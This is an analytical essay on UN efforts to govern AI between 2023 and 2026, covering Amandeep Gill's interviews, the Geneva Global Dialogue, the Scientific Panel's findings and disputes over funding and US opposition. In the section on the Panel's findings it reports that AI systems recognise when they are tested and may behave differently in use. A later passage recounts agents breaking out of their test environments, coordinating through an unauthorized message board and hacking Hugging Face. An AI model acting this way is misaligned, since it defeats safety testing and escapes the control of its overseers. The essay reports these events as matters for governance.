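Gill told UN News that the Dialogue would "for the first time" give all 193 countries a seat at the table in shaping international cooperation on AI governance. Taken literally, this is wrong, because every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, which adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States led the March resolution, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the July resolution, on capacity building. Gill himself had cited both to TIME as a reason for optimism. The Compact, which has its own commitments on AI, followed in September 2024.

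The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI even earlier, in November 2021. This is a weaker counterexample because the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. At the 2024 press conference, Artigas also distinguished ethics, which is about what people should do, from governance, which is about making sure that they do it. The Dialogue cannot make sure of that either, so it would hardly count as governance by her definition.

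Lennon's claim is harder to defend than Gill's. He wrote that the launch meeting on 25 September 2025 was the first time all member states would have a say in how international AI governance develops, but they had all had a say a month earlier, when the General Assembly created the Dialogue. He also wrote that they had endorsed the resolution unanimously, but the UN General Assembly record shows that it passed without a vote, meaning no country insisted on one. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, took the consensus as a sign of "broad support", which is safer, because a government can let a text pass despite serious doubts about it.

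The UN set up a new regular meeting on AI governance, open to every member state and with its own scientific panel. Small states no longer have to wait for an invitation from the G7 or a summit host. They do have to pay for their travel, though, and under the resolution any help with those costs depends on voluntary donors.

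## 2026: the Geneva interview and the first results of the new bodies

UN News interviewed Gill again on 6 July 2026, as the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. In the two answers the UN published, he explained why the UN should play a central role in governing AI and what he feared would happen if governments got it wrong.

Gill gave two reasons for the UN to have a central role. It offers "the most inclusive platform on the globe" for discussing AI, since companies, civil society and independent scientists take part alongside governments from all 193 member states. It also has a "bedrock of norms" on human rights, sustainable development and the environment, which could be a basis for governing AI. Gill added that the world had recognized these strengths by meeting in Geneva. This overstated the support, because the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, had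 objected to both new bodies in February.

### Power "in a few zip codes"

Gill mainly feared inequality. He said that if governments failed, there would probably be "an immense concentration of tech power and wealth in a few zip codes", and humanity would struggle to deal with machines controlled by very few people. He also expected AI to harm individuals and "perhaps" whole societies.

He had used the same phrase on 15 May in a video address to a conference at Seattle University. In its report on the talk, GeekWire (2026) contrasted the millions of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) in big companies' clusters with the fewer than 1,000 available in all of Africa for training models on local-language data. Africa has 54 countries and more than 1.5 billion people. The African figure probably leaves out GPUs used for other purposes, but the gap would still be enormous if the total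 were many times higher.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) provided firmer evidence in its preliminary report, published five days before the interview. It estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving 10% for everyone else. At the report's launch, co-chair Maria Ressa said that US institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13 (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*). Because these figures are national, they support Gill's general point better than his image of a few postal districts.

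Whether the gap lasts depends on how AI develops. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said at the launch that if progress levels off soon, other countries will catch up. If it continues at its present pace, the leaders will probably pull further ahead and could use AI to dominate others economically and militarily. In May, Gill proposed supporting local research and community projects in poorer countries. That would work much better if progress levels off. If it doesn't, a country with a few thousand more GPUs could adapt models to its own languages but would still depend on foreign companies for the most powerful ones.

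In 2023 the concentration of power was one risk among many for Gill, and by 2026 it had become his main theme. The environment was also more prominent. He warned in May that AI's demand for energy already threatened national climate targets, and that the burden fell disproportionately on low-income countries. His case for the UN had become more modest. In 2023 he had talked about the UN's authority and the "compliance pressure" that could come from human rights treaties, but in Geneva he asked only for "some kind of shared norms". He did not mention disinformation in Geneva, but he had discussed it in May, so he probably ran out of time.

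### The vote on the Panel

More than 2,600 people applied for the Panel's 40 places. The General Assembly approved Guterres's list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States asked for the vote and opposed the list along with Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Another 72 countries did not vote, so about 60% of the UN's members voted for the appointments.

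The members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. Only the United States, China and Germany have two members each. The Panel first met online in March, then held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 virtual ones. Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. The United Nations expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

### What the Panel found

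The Panel found that AI has large benefits and serious dangers, and thought the ability to manage the dangers was falling behind. More than 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. But AI chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs have contributed to severe mental health incidents, some of them fatal.

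Its strongest warnings concern AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. In one study the Panel cited, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. There is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones. Leading systems are also getting better at recognizing when they are being tested, which can make the results misleading. This is a serious problem for regulators because a system could pass a safety test and then behave differently in use.

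The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

Gill had promised in 2025 that the Panel would narrow the "cone of uncertainty" around AI, and on some questions it did. Its forty members, from very different countries, agreed that power is concentrated and control is unreliable. Ressa called their shared findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But the future of AI remained as uncertain as before. Bengio said that progress could stall within a month, or that AI could speed up its own development by doing more of the research. Some people in AI companies thought this acceleration might happen within 18 months to two years, but he did not know whether they were right. According to Ressa, forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten.

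Gill told UN News in *‘The science is here’* (2026) that the inequalities described in the report were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Independently verified" goes too far, because the Panel reviews existing research without repeating it. Governments can also set the findings aside.

Reporters at the launch wanted recommendations as well as findings. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse new models before release, given that the US government had just withdrawn and then restored access to two such models, Mythos and Fable 5. An AFP journalist said that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem without recommending solutions, and that this "didn't work".

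Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He and many colleagues campaign on policy elsewhere. If the Panel recommended policies, governments that disliked them would also have a reason to attack the science. This is a good reason to keep science and policy separate, but the Panel does not seem to have done so perfectly. Ressa said the report's strongest directional claim was that governments should regulate the systems that manipulate people instead of policing individual posts, which is close to a recommendation.

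### Where Bengio goes further than Gill

UN News interviewed the co-chairs of both bodies. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, expressed views much like Gill's. He hoped AI could be "a great equalizer", but said developing countries worried they might fall behind and never catch up. His fellow co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also spoke about the divide between countries with strong infrastructure and those still struggling with basic connectivity.

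In the Geneva interview, Gill worried that a few people would control powerful machines. Bengio was more worried about the machines themselves. He warned of catastrophic harm from malicious users and also from AI acting "on its own", outside anyone's control. Gill had told the Seattle conference that AI was a "relatively minor risk" for now, though he thought it could become a systemic one and draw countries into conflicts they could not control.

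The two fears can call for different policies. Spreading powerful AI more widely would reduce the inequality that troubles Gill, but it could also give access to more people who would misuse it, and it would do nothing to stop a system from acting on its own.

Events soon gave Bengio's concern more weight. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a brief on AI agents that the Panel published in September. The brief recounted how autonomous agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its publication shows that the Panel can respond to events between its yearly reports.

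### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Attendance at the Dialogue was high, though the counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. On either count, Guterres was wrong to tell the opening session that 193 nations were stepping through the door together. Every country was invited, as Gill had promised, but at least a few did not attend.

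The co-chairs later published their summary. Its recurring themes included building capacity, protecting children and cooperating across borders. Few governments would disagree with any of these, but the meeting's mandate left little room to go further.

Guterres made the more specific proposals. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can access before releasing it, prevent it from making sexual images of them, and connect a child in distress to a human. He had also recently asked companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a network on capacity building. These initiatives may do some good, but they depend on companies and governments choosing to take part.

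### Money and independence

Under the resolution that created the two bodies, Guterres had to support them "within existing resources", and by early 2026 the UN was running out of money. At his February press conference (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*), the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease asked how a system with no money could support the Panel. Guterres said he had no doubt about finding funds for something of global interest. He also expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules.

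He was partly right. On 30 June member states agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN would no longer have to return unspent money it had never received. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, gave the Panel money or help in kind. Its secretariat acknowledged that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The Panel therefore has some new money, but it relies on a few donors who could stop giving.

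Developing countries are still waiting for a Global Fund for AI. In Geneva, Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for one. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) puts the fund at three billion dollars. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, so the fund would equal less than 1% of that year's investment. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that commitments need financing and measurable progress.

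Gill's position raises a question about the Panel's independence. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the Panel's members that they were independent of every institution, "including the United Nations", and introduced Gill as the coordinator of their secretariat. Staff from Gill's office handle the Panel's fundraising, logistics and communications, and officials from several UN agencies act as rapporteurs.

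The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set out its safeguards in the report. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The three people who help with drafting are from the United Nations University and answer to the Panel on anything of substance. The members had full discretion over what to include in the report.

These rules should stop Gill from editing the science, and Bengio's willingness to go further than him is good evidence that they work. The Panel's dependence on his office for money and publicity is harder to remove. It could, for example, make members reluctant to criticize the UN's work on AI, even if nobody asked them to hold back. Before the Panel started work, the United Kingdom had urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures, which would help outsiders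 judge the Panel's independence.

### The United States and civil society

The US representative told the General Assembly in February that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

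Other governments disagreed. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that these countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance. Spain argued that AI makes countries so interdependent that none can build the necessary rules alone. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel, so the United States was at odds with many of its allies.

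Neither body can regulate anything, so the charge of regulation is wrong as a description, though it is more plausible as a prediction. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later Guterres was asking for something close to the global governance Kratsios had opposed.

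The United States accepts some cooperation on AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow US agreement with China on AI incidents, a subject that governments had left out of the Dialogue's mandate. At home, President Trump brought together technology executives in September to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Washington seems to prefer deals with a few powerful parties to a forum where every country has a say, which is close to the opposite of Gill's case for the UN.

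Civil society groups had different complaints. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, said he felt "a bit uneasy" (Chima, 2026). He said the world had not finished getting digital governance right and was now under great pressure to leap ahead to AI. He thought AI governance should learn from older processes such as the Internet Governance Forum, where campaigners and engineers already work with governments.

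ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* cites two other speakers. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, said that too many of these discussions take place in Geneva. Urvashi Aneja, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said that poorer countries often lack people who can oversee AI systems, and that this divide gets little attention. The shortage is a problem for the Panel too, because a shared report is of limited use to a government with nobody to apply it.

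### From Geneva to 2027

By September AI had become a major subject at the UN. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's yearly debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems.

Guterres then went further at a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. He urged member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, an idea Gill had supported in 2023. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should build on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's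 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A year is very little time for governments to agree on independent oversight. They needed 11 months to agree on the rules for a panel and a meeting that place no obligations on them. Oversight would require much more of them, and the country with most of the computing power opposes it. Voluntary testing standards seem a more realistic goal for 2027.

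Governments will have two obvious opportunities to work on it. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. The review of the Global Digital Compact is due the same year. Emrys Schoemaker, who works for a research centre of the United Nations University, argued that the review's scope will matter a great deal. The review could check only progress on the Compact's own commitments, or it could also examine arrangements outside the Compact, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries led by China founded in July.

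Schoemaker also proposed that governments review one another's digital policies, as they already do with human rights at the UN. Such reviews would fit Gill's old idea of "soft pressure" and would not require a treaty. But governments would have to agree to be reviewed, and the United States might well refuse.

Guterres will not lead any of this, because his term ends on 31 December. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Security Council had failed to choose a successor after ten straw polls. Gill's future also depends on that choice. UN News does not appear to have interviewed him about AI since the Geneva interview.
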